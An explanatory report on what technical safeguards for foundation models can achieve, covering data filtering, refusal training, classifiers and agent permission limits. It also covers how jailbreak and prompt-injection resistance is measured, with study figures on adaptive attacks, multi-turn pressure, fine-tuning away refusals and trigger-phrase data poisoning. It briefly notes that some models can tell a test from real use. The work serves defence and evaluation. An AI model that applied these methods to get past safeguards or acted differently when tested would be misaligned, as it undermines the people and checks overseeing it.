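# What technical mitigations for foundation models can and cannot achieve

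## What mitigations are and what kinds of limit they meet

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on foundation models, as do most coding assistants. The models' breadth makes them useful but also creates risks. A fraudster can use one to write scam letters, a patient can get a confident but false answer about a medicine, and an attacker can hide instructions in a web page that a model reads and follows.

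A mitigation is anything people do to make such harms rarer or milder. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) collected 831 of them from 13 policy and technical documents. The largest group, with 295 entries, covers operating processes such as testing and incident handling. Technical mitigations are those that change the model or the software around it. Those that target deliberate misuse are usually called safeguards.

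The broadest review of how well technical mitigations work is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. They conclude, from evidence published before December 2025, that technical safeguards "are improving but still show significant limitations". Attackers now have to work harder to get harmful output, but users can still sometimes get it by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. False statements have also become less common, according to the report's press release (International AI Safety Report, 2026), but Bengio and colleagues judge that current techniques do not reduce failures enough for many high-stakes uses.

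### How a model is made, and where mitigations act

Developers build a foundation model in stages. They first gather text, images and other data, largely from the internet, then delete duplicates, drop poor material and often remove some harmful content. The model itself is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. In the next stage, pretraining, computers adjust these weights over billions or trillions of examples until the model has learned the patterns in the data. This stage uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars.

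The result, a base model, encodes a great deal of knowledge but does not reliably follow instructions and has not been trained on which requests to decline. Developers address both problems in post-training, which consists mostly of fine-tuning, or further training on a much smaller set of examples. They train the model to imitate good answers. They also have people or other models rate its answers, then adjust the weights to make highly rated kinds of answer more likely.

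A company turns a model into a product by building a system around it. ChatGPT, for instance, is a system that joins several models, such as GPT-5, to a chat window, web access and other software. At this stage the company can add filters that check the system's inputs and outputs. It can also connect the model to tools, such as a browser or a file system, to make an agent that carries out tasks.

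A company releasing a model can keep the weights on its own servers and let people send requests through a website or an API, which lets other programs use the model. The company can then see how people use the model, fix faults for everyone at once and close accounts. Alternatively, it can publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". Nobody can recall an open-weight model. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which stops many casual users, but anyone who saved a copy still has it. Some companies choose an option in between, keeping the weights but letting customers fine-tune the model on the company's servers, where the company can screen the training data.

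| Method | Stage | Harm it targets | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Before pretraining | Dangerous knowledge, such as how to make weapons | Anyone who can fine-tune the model on the missing material or supply it in a prompt |
| Unlearning | After pretraining | Particular dangerous knowledge or abilities | Anyone who can fine-tune the model, often with little data |
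| Training to refuse | Post-training | Help for people with harmful aims | Anyone who can fine-tune the model |
| Training for accuracy | Post-training | False statements | Anyone who can fine-tune the model, though this harm needs no attacker |
| Classifiers on inputs and outputs | System integration | Misuse through the interface | The operator; with open weights, anyone who runs the model |
| Limits on an agent's permissions | System integration | Damaging actions, including ones an attacker has planted | Whoever configures the agent |
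| Watermarks | When the system generates content | Passing off AI-made content as human work | Anyone who alters the content enough |
| Monitoring of accounts | After release | Repeated or organised misuse | The operator; absent where people run open weights themselves |

A jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, bypasses refusal training without removing it. Removing a mitigation requires access, and the kind of access and the resources needed vary widely. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could reuse alignment methods, compares what it takes to rewrite each layer of control. Changing the pretraining data requires the whole training pipeline and very large computing resources. Changing the post-training requires the weights and moderate to high resources. Someone with access to the running system can change its run-time controls easily and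 with few resources.

That ranking makes filtered training data look safer than it is. An attacker doesn't need to repeat the pretraining to restore the missing knowledge. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, points out that people can add it back through fine-tuning or paste it into the prompt. The protection comes from the attacker needing to have that knowledge first.

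### Four kinds of limit

People who say that a mitigation "doesn't work" may mean any of four things. A rule-maker who confuses them may demand the impossible or excuse a fault that engineers could fix.

If its assumptions hold, a theorem can rule something out for every method, including methods nobody has invented yet. For example, a filter that sees only the text of a request cannot refuse a poisoner and serve a vaccine researcher when both type the same words, however well it is engineered. The proof no longer applies if the system also knows who is asking. Frontier Model Forum describes such an arrangement, in which a developer gives verified medical researchers a version with fewer restrictions on discussing pathogens. Proofs that a model is safe also depend on their assumptions. Bengio and colleagues note that these proofs assume the model will meet the same conditions in use as in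 testing, and that nobody can yet scale them to large models.

When attackers beat a defence in an experiment, the result is stronger evidence about current products than about what is possible. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in a *Second Key Update* to the previous edition of their report, state that attackers with ten tries succeeded about half the time with prompt injection, an attack that slips instructions into what a model reads. That figure describes only the attackers and major models tested, which were released up to the summer of 2025. The success rate had been falling slightly, and a later model may do better. Likewise, a defence that survives a test has withstood only the attackers who tried to beat it, so tests by attackers who adapt to the defence are stronger evidence than tests using a fixed list of old attacks.

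Other limits are trade-offs, where more protection is possible but makes something else worse. Many filters score each text for how harmful it looks, and the operator chooses the score at which blocking starts. Lowering that threshold catches more dangerous requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Only a better filter reduces both kinds of error. Dangerous knowledge is harder to separate from harmless knowledge than dangerous requests are from harmless ones, because the virology that helps someone design a vaccine can also help someone alter a pathogen. Each extra check also uses computing power and adds delay.

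Researchers disagree about how much of the performance loss is avoidable. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in another paper titled *Position*, conjecture that most of the performance lost in safety training comes from suppressing abilities, and little from teaching a model to follow people's intentions. As support, they point to models that refuse harmless questions. But developers do both kinds of training together, so the conjecture is hard to test.

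The last kind of limit is that nobody can measure how well the method works, sometimes because its details are secret. Google's Vertex AI, a service for running models, offers customers adjustable filters for four categories of harm, but *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that the weights and thresholds of the underlying classifiers are proprietary. Outsiders therefore have to infer the filters' strength by testing them.

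Even if everything were published, test results would be hard to interpret. When a model fails to show a dangerous ability in a test, the ability may be gone, or it may be hidden and ready to return after a little more training. Siddiqui and colleagues call these removal and suppression, and they say that current benchmarks often cannot tell them apart. Some models can also distinguish a test from real use, which makes good behaviour in the test weaker evidence. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), this makes it doubtful that AI developers can choose measures as ordinary safety engineering does, by estimating in advance how much risk each will remove.

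### Why the answer depends on the attacker

Whether a mitigation works can only be judged against a specified attacker. A threat model is a description of who that attacker is, what access and budget they have, and what they want. Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse requests for help with a weapon, and three people try to get that help.

Training a model to refuse is usually enough to stop a curious user who asks the question outright and gives up when refused.

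A skilled attacker with a budget rephrases the request, asks for it in pieces and keeps going. Defences have a poor record against such attacks. Bengio and colleagues describe a crowd-sourced effort to attack leading models in which participants found more than 60,000 attacks that made a model break its own company's rules. Persistence also matters. If every try has the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The reported success rate for prompt injection is one half in ten tries, which gives a *p* of about 7%. A defence that stops 93% of attempts would thus fail half the time against someone with ten tries, and about 97% of the time against someone with fifty. Real attackers also learn from their failures, which raises their chance of success, though an operator can lower it by suspending accounts after a few blocked requests,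 which reduces *n*.

Someone who has a model's weights doesn't need a cleverly worded prompt to get past its refusals. Frontier Model Forum reports that further training on harmful examples, sometimes only dozens, can quickly undo them. This person also runs the model without any filters that the developer ran on its own servers. Many people who download a model will have neither the skill nor the wish to retrain it this way, so the concern is the few who have both.

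These results come from separate experiments, so they give an order of difficulty but no common scale. They show that the ranking of methods depends on the attacker. A classifier in front of a hosted model may be among its best protections, but it gives no protection against someone running a downloaded copy. For open-weight models, Siddiqui and colleagues regard control of the training data as the most robust defence, despite the difficulty of filtering it.

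Guidance documents often recommend mitigations without saying which risk they should reduce. This was true of many of the 831 mitigations that the MIT AI Risk Initiative collected, and it is hard to see what a test of such a mitigation would measure. For some harms, the threat model has no attacker. For example, a person may ask about a medicine in good faith and get a false answer. The risk then depends on how often ordinary users get such answers and how much damage follows.

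### Preventing a harm, making it costlier, detecting it afterwards

Few mitigations strictly prevent a harm. Limits on what an agent may do come closest. If the surrounding software gives an agent no way to move money, the agent cannot empty a bank account, even if an attacker has hidden instructions in the text it reads. Siddiqui and colleagues accept that such controls can give firm guarantees in some cases, which training cannot. But the same limit also stops the agent from paying bills. Filtering the training data is also meant to prevent harm, but a model may piece together a dangerous ability from harmless knowledge that the filter left in.

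Most safeguards make misuse slower, harder or more expensive. Siddiqui and colleagues defend this as a worthwhile goal in its own right, arguing that most realistic attackers have limited resources, even if an attacker with unlimited resources and full access would still get through. The argument is strong for fraud, where many people each want a modest profit and added expense deters many of them, but weaker for a biological weapon, where one determined group is enough. Safeguards also have to remain hard to break. Some evidence in the *Second Key Update* by Bengio and colleagues suggests that breaking them is getting easier relative to building them. For example, as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data can make a model produce unwanted output when given a particular prompt.

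Detection works after the event. An operator who keeps logs can review them to find what the live filters missed, such as one harmful task spread across several accounts, and can then close the accounts or call the police. Logs cost little to store, but they contain private conversations that users may not want kept. They are most useful against harms that take time or repetition, such as a long fraud campaign, and of little use when a single answer is enough to cause the harm. The operator must also be able to see the activity, and a developer receives no records from a copy of an open-weight model running on a private computer. A watermark, which is a hidden statistical pattern in generated content, partly solves that problem because it stays in the text or picture, at least until someone edits it out.

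## How the strength of a safeguard is measured

Testers usually run a list of known attacks against a safeguard and report the share that produce the harmful result, called the attack success rate. Testing against a fixed list, known as static testing, takes few resources and is easy to repeat, but it tends to overstate protection because real attackers can use attacks that aren't on the list.

### Why static tests overstate protection

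Attacks usually get onto a public list because they worked on an earlier model. Many developers use these lists to build their defences, so a good score may only show that a defence stops the attacks it was built to stop. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the rate rose above 90% for most when attackers adapted to each one.

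The automated attacks all follow the same loop. A program proposes an attack, tries it on the defended model, scores the response and uses the best attempts to write the next round. The search version uses a language model to rewrite promising attacks, with a limit of 800 queries per scenario. The reinforcement-learning version also updates the attacking model's weights, so it gets better at writing attacks over time.

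| Type of defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Extra instructions help the model keep to its task or refuse | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching: above 95%; RPO: 96% to 98% |
| Training | Developers fine-tune the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers and StruQ: 100%; MetaSecAlign: 96% |
| Filtering | A separate classifier looks for attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor: 90% or more; PIGuard: 71% |
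| Secret knowledge | A hidden check looks for signs that planted text has diverted the model | Data Sentinel: every case; MELON: 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The gap was widest for defences such as Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. Spotlighting puts special markers around trusted text, while Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues tested both on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office tasks while reading material that contains planted instructions. The benchmark's fixed attack succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the search attack succeeded more than 95%.

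The detailed results vary more than those two numbers suggest. The 1% came from combining Spotlighting with a model already trained against prompt injection. On Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed attack worked 28% of the time with Spotlighting and 30% without it, so even the static test gave little reason to trust the defence. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini held up best against the search, which broke it in 47% of scenarios with Spotlighting, 69% with Prompt Sandwiching and 75% with neither. It is also the clearest case of a misleading static test, because the fixed attack never worked on it even with no added defence. Nasr and colleagues believe that a bigger budget would raise the search's success rates on GPT-5 Mini, but they didn't test this.

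Human attackers did even better than the automated search. Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 participants attacked agents with and without defences. In every challenge, at least one participant succeeded. On the 29 scenarios that both the participants and the search attempted, the participants together succeeded in all of them and the search in 69%. That comparison favours the humans, because many people worked on each scenario and the search had only one run. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios, and the best of them succeeded in 75%, while the other two did worse than the search.

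These results can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues followed the evaluation procedure that each defence's developers had used. The 71% for PIGuard and the 100% for Circuit Breakers therefore come from different tasks and different definitions of success. Nasr and colleagues also set no limit in principle on the attacker's computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. By their standard, a defence that a cluster of chips can break in 24 hours isn't secure. That standard is normal in cryptography but harsh for a safeguard that is only supposed to make misuse harder, and they accept that filters can still stop unsophisticated attackers. They also left out agents that plan all their actions before reading any untrusted text, because their attack was bound to fail against those in most scenarios. The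 paper is therefore stronger evidence against the way developers had tested these 12 defences than against defences in general.

An attack success rate also means little without a measure of what the system can still do, because a filter that blocked everything would have a rate of zero. PIGuard was one of the more resistant filters, but Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks with it, down from 74%.

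Static tests can also rank models in the wrong order. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that Cisco tested 15 closed models with single prompts and with conversations in which the attacker keeps pressing after a refusal. In conversations, the attack success rate rose from about 18% to 73% against Gemini 3 Pro, and from a few percent to nearly 25% against GPT-5.4. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly on single prompts but had the lowest attack success rate of all the models in conversations, at about 8%.

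### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which becomes large after enough attempts even when *p* is small. In one of the competition's challenges, against GPT-5 Mini with Prompt Sandwiching, only about 0.2% of submissions succeeded. At that rate, an attacker needs about 350 attempts for an even chance of success and about 1,500 for a 95% chance.

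Those are small numbers for a computer program. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, uses such programs. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes AISI staff sending a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it gave instructions for making a biological weapon.

The formula overstates a defence's strength when attackers learn from their failures, and understates it when a target resists a given method however often the attacker repeats it. In the automated search by Nasr and colleagues, success usually levelled off after 100 to 200 queries, whereas under the formula it would keep climbing towards 100%. The safest practice is to measure success at a stated number of attempts. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the public tracker run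 by Gray Swan, an AI safety company, reports how often prompt injection succeeds within 15 attacks, with figures ranging from 2.3% to 94.3%.

A second calculation applies when every attack in a test fails. Suppose a tester makes *n* independent attempts and none succeeds. The true success rate may still be above zero, but it is unlikely to be high, since a high rate would probably have produced at least one success. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which *n* straight failures would happen only 5% of the time:

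(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Since ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, taking logarithms gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 300 failed attacks, the tester can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 1%.

A safeguard that blocks 300 test attempts in a row could still let through 1% of attempts on average. At that rate, an attacker who also made 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of getting through at least once. A test therefore needs many more attempts than the attack it represents. To be 95% confident that someone with 100 attempts has no more than a 5% chance of success, the tester needs nearly 6,000 failed attempts in a row.

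The bound also applies only to attacks like those tested. Nasr and colleagues ran the fixed attack on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, and it failed against the undefended GPT-5 Mini every time. By the formula, that attack's success rate is below 4%, but the search attack's rate on the same model was 75%. No number of further trials with the fixed attack would have revealed this weakness. For the same reason, Nasr and colleagues hold that experiments can never prove a defence robust.

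### Cost in dollars

If a determined attacker can eventually break most safeguards, a safeguard's strength can be measured by how much effort breaking it takes. *TRACE* (2026) divides the attacker's average effort per goal by the share of goals achieved. For example, an attacker who uses 20 queries on each harmful request and succeeds with one request in ten needs 200 queries per success on average. Dividing this figure by the equivalent figure for the same model without the defence shows how many times more effort the attack takes with the defence in place. Some defences add almost no effort. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, a successful search against Gemini 2.5 Pro took a median of 13 queries without Spotlighting and 14 with it.

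FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, has tried to express this effort in dollars. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) reports its July 2026 tests of four companies' flagship models. The team collected 67 jailbreak techniques, largely from public sources, and combined them at random into 1,000 attacks. An experienced red-teamer then chose another 500 combinations. The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. A jailbreak counts as universal if it works on more than three quarters of the requests in at least one domain. To save money, the team first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and dropped it from any domain where it failed on more than half. Only attacks that also passed a second round faced the full set of 72 requests.

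| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above an estimated $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above an estimated $14,000 |

The $58 is what the team spent querying Grok 4.5, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. It is roughly what an attacker who already had FAR.AI's toolkit would expect to pay to find one. It leaves out the work of building the toolkit, and it isn't a market price, as FAR.AI points out in its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). FAR.AI also claims there that $58 was enough to get harmful information in every domain, but the technical report doesn't support that. The team found no universal jailbreak for Grok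 4.5 in biology, and a jailbreak needed to work in only one domain to count.

The $58 figure is probably too high for a skilled attacker. About 6% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's. When the team repeated each of 180 technical requests ten times without a jailbreak, Grok 4.5 gave a harmful answer at least once to 15 of them.

The $14,000 is an estimated lower bound, because the team found no jailbreak whose cost it could report. Timm and colleagues combine the cost of testing each attack with a bound from the 3/*n* rule. Under this rule, if none of 1,000 random attacks is universal, then probably fewer than about 0.3% of such attacks are, and an attacker would have to test at least 333 on average to find one. The estimate depends on how much testing FAR.AI did as well as on how strong the models are, so another 1,000 failed attacks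 would have roughly doubled it without any change to either model.

The bound also applies to only one kind of attacker. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, which repeatedly query a model and adjust to its responses. They describe these attacks, which Nasr and colleagues used, as expensive but particularly effective against the best-defended models. Unlike the other two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood a broad set of cheap, publicly known techniques, but the leaderboard doesn't show how much it would cost to break them with an adaptive attack.

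Even for the models that broke, the estimated cost depends heavily on how it is calculated. FAR.AI's announcement puts the cost for Grok 4.5 at $24 in cyber, its cheapest domain. A second estimate in the technical report, which accounts for near-duplicate jailbreaks and the expense of confirming that a jailbreak works reliably, puts the cyber cost at $206, the highest of the four domains in which the model broke. The models ranked in the same order under every setting the team tried, so the ranking is more reliable than any single cost estimate.

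The measured strength of a safeguard also depends on how successful jailbreaks are identified. The team used a program to judge the answers and checked it against human labels on 600 of them. The program missed 24% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2% of the failures, so the true number of universal jailbreaks may be higher. Neither the program nor the human labellers checked whether the harmful answers were correct. Jailbreaking can make a model less competent, though the strongest models lose less. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that jailbreaks reduced benchmark performance by an average of 33.1% for Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, but only 7.7% for its larger Opus 4.6. A draft rating scheme from the Frontier Model Forum scores how easily an attacker can find a jailbreak separately from how much they gain from it, according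 to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*.

### Cost in expert time

AISI measures the effort needed to break a safeguard by how long its own specialists take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. The specialists broke the first system's safeguards against biological misuse in ten minutes, using an attack that was already public. The second system took them more than seven hours, and they had to develop a new attack. AISI attributes such progress to extra layers of safeguards and to more effort by companies to find and fix universal jailbreaks.

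That is a 40-fold increase in effort, a large improvement for six months. But the better safeguards still did not stop experts who had enough time. AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, including the one that took seven hours, and its jailbreaks produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

The increase comes from two systems, in one of the domains that companies defend most heavily, so it shows what is possible, not how fast the industry is improving. Davies, who leads the AISI team that uses attack time, calls it "a pretty rough metric" in *State of Jailbreaks*. A single time for a model can hide a weak domain. He describes one model that took about five hours to break for biological requests but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Times also varied across recent models from different companies, from about 30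 minutes to about five hours.

Expert time also measures the effort needed to find a jailbreak, not the effort needed to use one. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack, but a novice could instead copy a published one. The ten-minute result shows how fast a known attack can work if the developer hasn't fixed the weakness. The seven hours are a real barrier only if the jailbreak stays secret or the developer fixes the weakness quickly.

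Developers also can't count on more capable models to be harder to attack. Using results from a public attack competition, AISI found that differences in general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attack. New versions don't reliably improve in every domain either. With expert guidance, Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but they found at least as many for Grok 4.5 as for Grok 4.3 in each of the other four domains. Reports of test results therefore need to state the version and the domain, and developers need to repeat the test with each release.

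AISI's more recent results don't show whether the effort needed for an attack is still rising. In May 2026 The New York Times reported that Davies's team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest version of ChatGPT. That is close to the seven hours in the earlier biology test, but hacking has different safeguards, and the newspaper gave no earlier hacking time for comparison.

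## Filtering the training data and limiting what is memorised

Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing it from the training data, so that a jailbreak cannot extract it. They can also limit how much of the remaining text the model memorises, mainly to protect privacy. Both methods take effect before or during pretraining, so mistakes are expensive to correct. If the model still has an unwanted ability after filtering, the developer may have to train it again.

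### How a filtering pipeline works

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is one of the fullest public tests of filtering. Researchers from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute tried to produce models that know little about biological weapons but are otherwise normal.

The researchers first defined what to remove using WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology and laboratory methods. This material was a stand-in for the truly dangerous material. Experts wrote the questions to be close to weapons knowledge but harmless in themselves, which let the researchers publish most of their work.

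The next step was a keyword screen that took little compute. A language model drew up a list of specialist terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject, and a program searched the training data for them. EleutherAI's blog post on the project, *Deep Ignorance*, reports about 6,000 terms and more than 400 million training documents. The screen flagged any document with at least two of the terms as doubtful. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed and needed no further check.

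Doubtful documents could then go to a classifier, a small language model fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled examples. The classifier was meant to keep ordinary biology that happened to use words from the list. The whole pipeline used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

The team then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They added more text to the filtered data so that every model trained on the same amount. For the main stage of training, the filtered models' data excluded every document that the word list had caught, about 8% of the total. The team used the classifier to restore some of those documents only in a short final stage, and only for some models. The headline results are therefore due more to a crude word list than to the classifier.

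The filtered models were hard to test because always picking the longest answer gets 46% on WMDP-Bio, against 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone. They also added a format in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare them. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models showed no overall loss on tests of other school and university subjects, common sense and reading comprehension, though such tests could miss subtler damage from losing 8% of the documents.

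Anthropic found a much smaller effect. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained with and without text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Removing this text reduced accuracy on harmful questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on harmless tests. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction because random guessing scores 25%, so the filter removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points that the model had scored above chance. Because even the unfiltered model scored only a little above chance, the experiment is a weak test of what filtering could do to a more knowledgeable model.

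Chen and colleagues at Anthropic also found that a classifier's test score is a poor guide to how well it filters real data. They compared six methods on artificial documents written by language models. The best was a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written rules, but running it over the whole training set would have cost too much. A much smaller fine-tuned model did almost as well. When the team combined the two to filter real data, a model trained on the filtered data knew slightly more about weapons than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents.

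Outsiders can rarely check what companies do with their own data. OpenAI has said it filtered hazardous biosecurity text out of the training data for an open-weight model. But Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the large developers "are incredibly secretive" about pretraining (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025). O'Brien and colleagues looked at several companies' public statements on filtering and found no precise details of what the companies had removed or how they had judged the results.

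### How long the ignorance lasts

To undo filtering in an open-weight model, an attacker has to train it on the kind of material that was removed. O'Brien and colleagues simulated this attack by fine-tuning their models on 305 million tokens of such text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models were still substantially resistant at the end. The team estimates that these models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining.

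One of those other safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles unrelated to weapons quickly undid it, but did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of weapons. A company that adapts an open-weight model to its own documents could therefore accidentally remove circuit breaking, but not the effect of filtering.

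Ten thousand steps still take only modest computing power. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect the text to be harder to get. The WMDP questions and datasets cost more than $200,000 to make, even though they cover only harmless stand-ins. Filtering should therefore work best against someone who has the chips but not the specialist texts, and worst against a state laboratory that has both.

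Leading models are much larger than the ones tested, so it is important to know whether the protection grows or shrinks with model size. To study this, Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, trying to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. They hid individual medical words and phrases rather than deleting whole documents, so the model could still learn from the rest of the page.

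At the largest model size tested, training on unfiltered data would need only about 1/7,000 of the computing power to predict medical text as well as the filtered model did. When whole documents were deleted instead, the figure was about 1/30. The first figure somewhat overstates the method's effect, because the training directly stopped the model from learning to predict medical words. But the filtered models also scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with only a slight loss in biology.

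Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew. Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few passages that the filter misses, so they call for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters. When they deliberately mislabelled a small share of the text, the filter became much less effective. A developer can compensate by deleting more text, but the model then gets worse at everything else.

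After training to refuse medical questions, a model filtered with Rathi and Radford's word-level method refused them about twice as often as an unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of other questions. This contradicts the common objection that a model has to understand a danger in order to refuse to help with it. A model filtered by removing whole documents refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones. Even the word-level method allowed only coarse control, because the filtered models struggled to tell one branch of medicine from another. If the filter had removed both neurology and infectious disease, a developer would have trouble getting the model to discuss the first but refuse questions about the second.

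### Why facts are easier to remove than skills

Filtering has worked less well against toxic language and general willingness to help with harm. O'Brien and colleagues point to two earlier experiments in which models trained on a smaller amount of harmful text were sometimes easier to jailbreak after safety training. They suspect that filtering works better for precise scientific facts because these come from a small number of documents, and a model won't learn them if those documents are deleted. Insulting someone or agreeing to a bad request takes no special knowledge, and a model can learn to do either from almost any text.

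The ability to write malicious software is likely to be hard to filter out, because most of it is ordinary programming, which developers want their models to learn. Deleting pages about malware might remove particular techniques, but the general skill would remain, and a capable programmer can often work out the techniques. The same problem exists in biology, but specialised steps account for more of the difficulty there.

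Models can also learn skills from text that no filter would flag. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, was trained on English documents but learned some basic French from a few French sentences quoted in them. A classifier looks for text about a subject, but the text that teaches an ability may not appear to be about that subject. Siddiqui and colleagues argue in *Position* that filtering therefore needs to find nearly all the data behind an ability, and that tracing abilities back to particular data remains an unsolved problem.

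A model that can't piece the missing information together from harmless knowledge may still be able to look it up. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each question. The filtered models did well because they could still read and reason about biology, even though they lacked the facts. Adding circuit breaking stopped the models from using the summaries, so each method protects against some attacks that the other doesn't. None of the models withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

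How much this weakness matters depends on how easy the missing information is to find. O'Brien and colleagues note that if a model can find it with a search tool, so can its user, who then gains little from the model's help. The model could still help, though, by explaining text that is easy to find but hard to understand. The weakness can even be useful when a model stays on a company's servers, because the company could give only verified researchers access to a filtered model connected to a restricted library.

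### Why a small amount of bad data is enough

Developers also have to worry about poisoning attacks, in which an attacker slips documents into the training data to give the model a hidden behaviour. The behaviour usually appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. Ordinary tests can easily miss it because they don't contain that phrase.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attacker needs a nearly constant number of poисoned samples, rather than a fixed percentage of the training data as earlier research had assumed. The earlier assumption made large models look safe, since even 0.1% of their training data is an enormous amount of text.

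The team trained 72 models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on data containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The planted behaviour was to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. One hundred documents weren't enough to plant it, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text.

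A rule that training data must be, for example, 99.99% clean would therefore do very little to prevent poisoning. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on 260 billion tokens, so the rule would allow 26 million poisoned ones. At the study's average document length, that is about 15,000 documents, 60 times as many as the successful attack used. The allowance would also grow with the dataset, while the number of documents an attacker needs would stay about the same.

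The share of poisoned documents that a filter catches is more informative, but only alongside an estimate of how many the attacker can plant. To cut 250 poisoned documents to 100, the number at which the attack failed, a filter has to catch 60%. If the attacker plants 10,000, it has to catch 99%. Limiting who can add text to the training data may help more than another round of cleaning, because it reduces the number of poisoned documents the filter has to find.

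These results don't show that 250 documents could plant a complicated behaviour in a leading model, because gibberish is simple to teach and 13 billion parameters is small by current standards. Souly and colleagues did find the same pattern when they taught a model to switch from English to German, and when they fine-tuned a model to obey harmful requests after a trigger. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching behaviour, but the rate varied in ways they couldn't explain.

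### Removing duplicates

Models sometimes repeat passages of their training data word for word. This can expose a private address or a copyrighted page, even if the text would pass a filter for dangerous content. A model is more likely to memorise a passage that appears many times, so developers delete extra copies. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing duplicate and near-duplicate passages for this reason, and also deleting sensitive personal details.

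Deduplication is sensible and requires few resources, but it does not guarantee that a model won't memorise a passage that appears only once. It also misses information repeated in different words, such as a person's address that appears in both a news story and a court record. Developers also often want some repetition. Google's training data for VaultGemma, a model built to protect privacy, included some high-quality documents up to seven times.

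### What differential privacy guarantees

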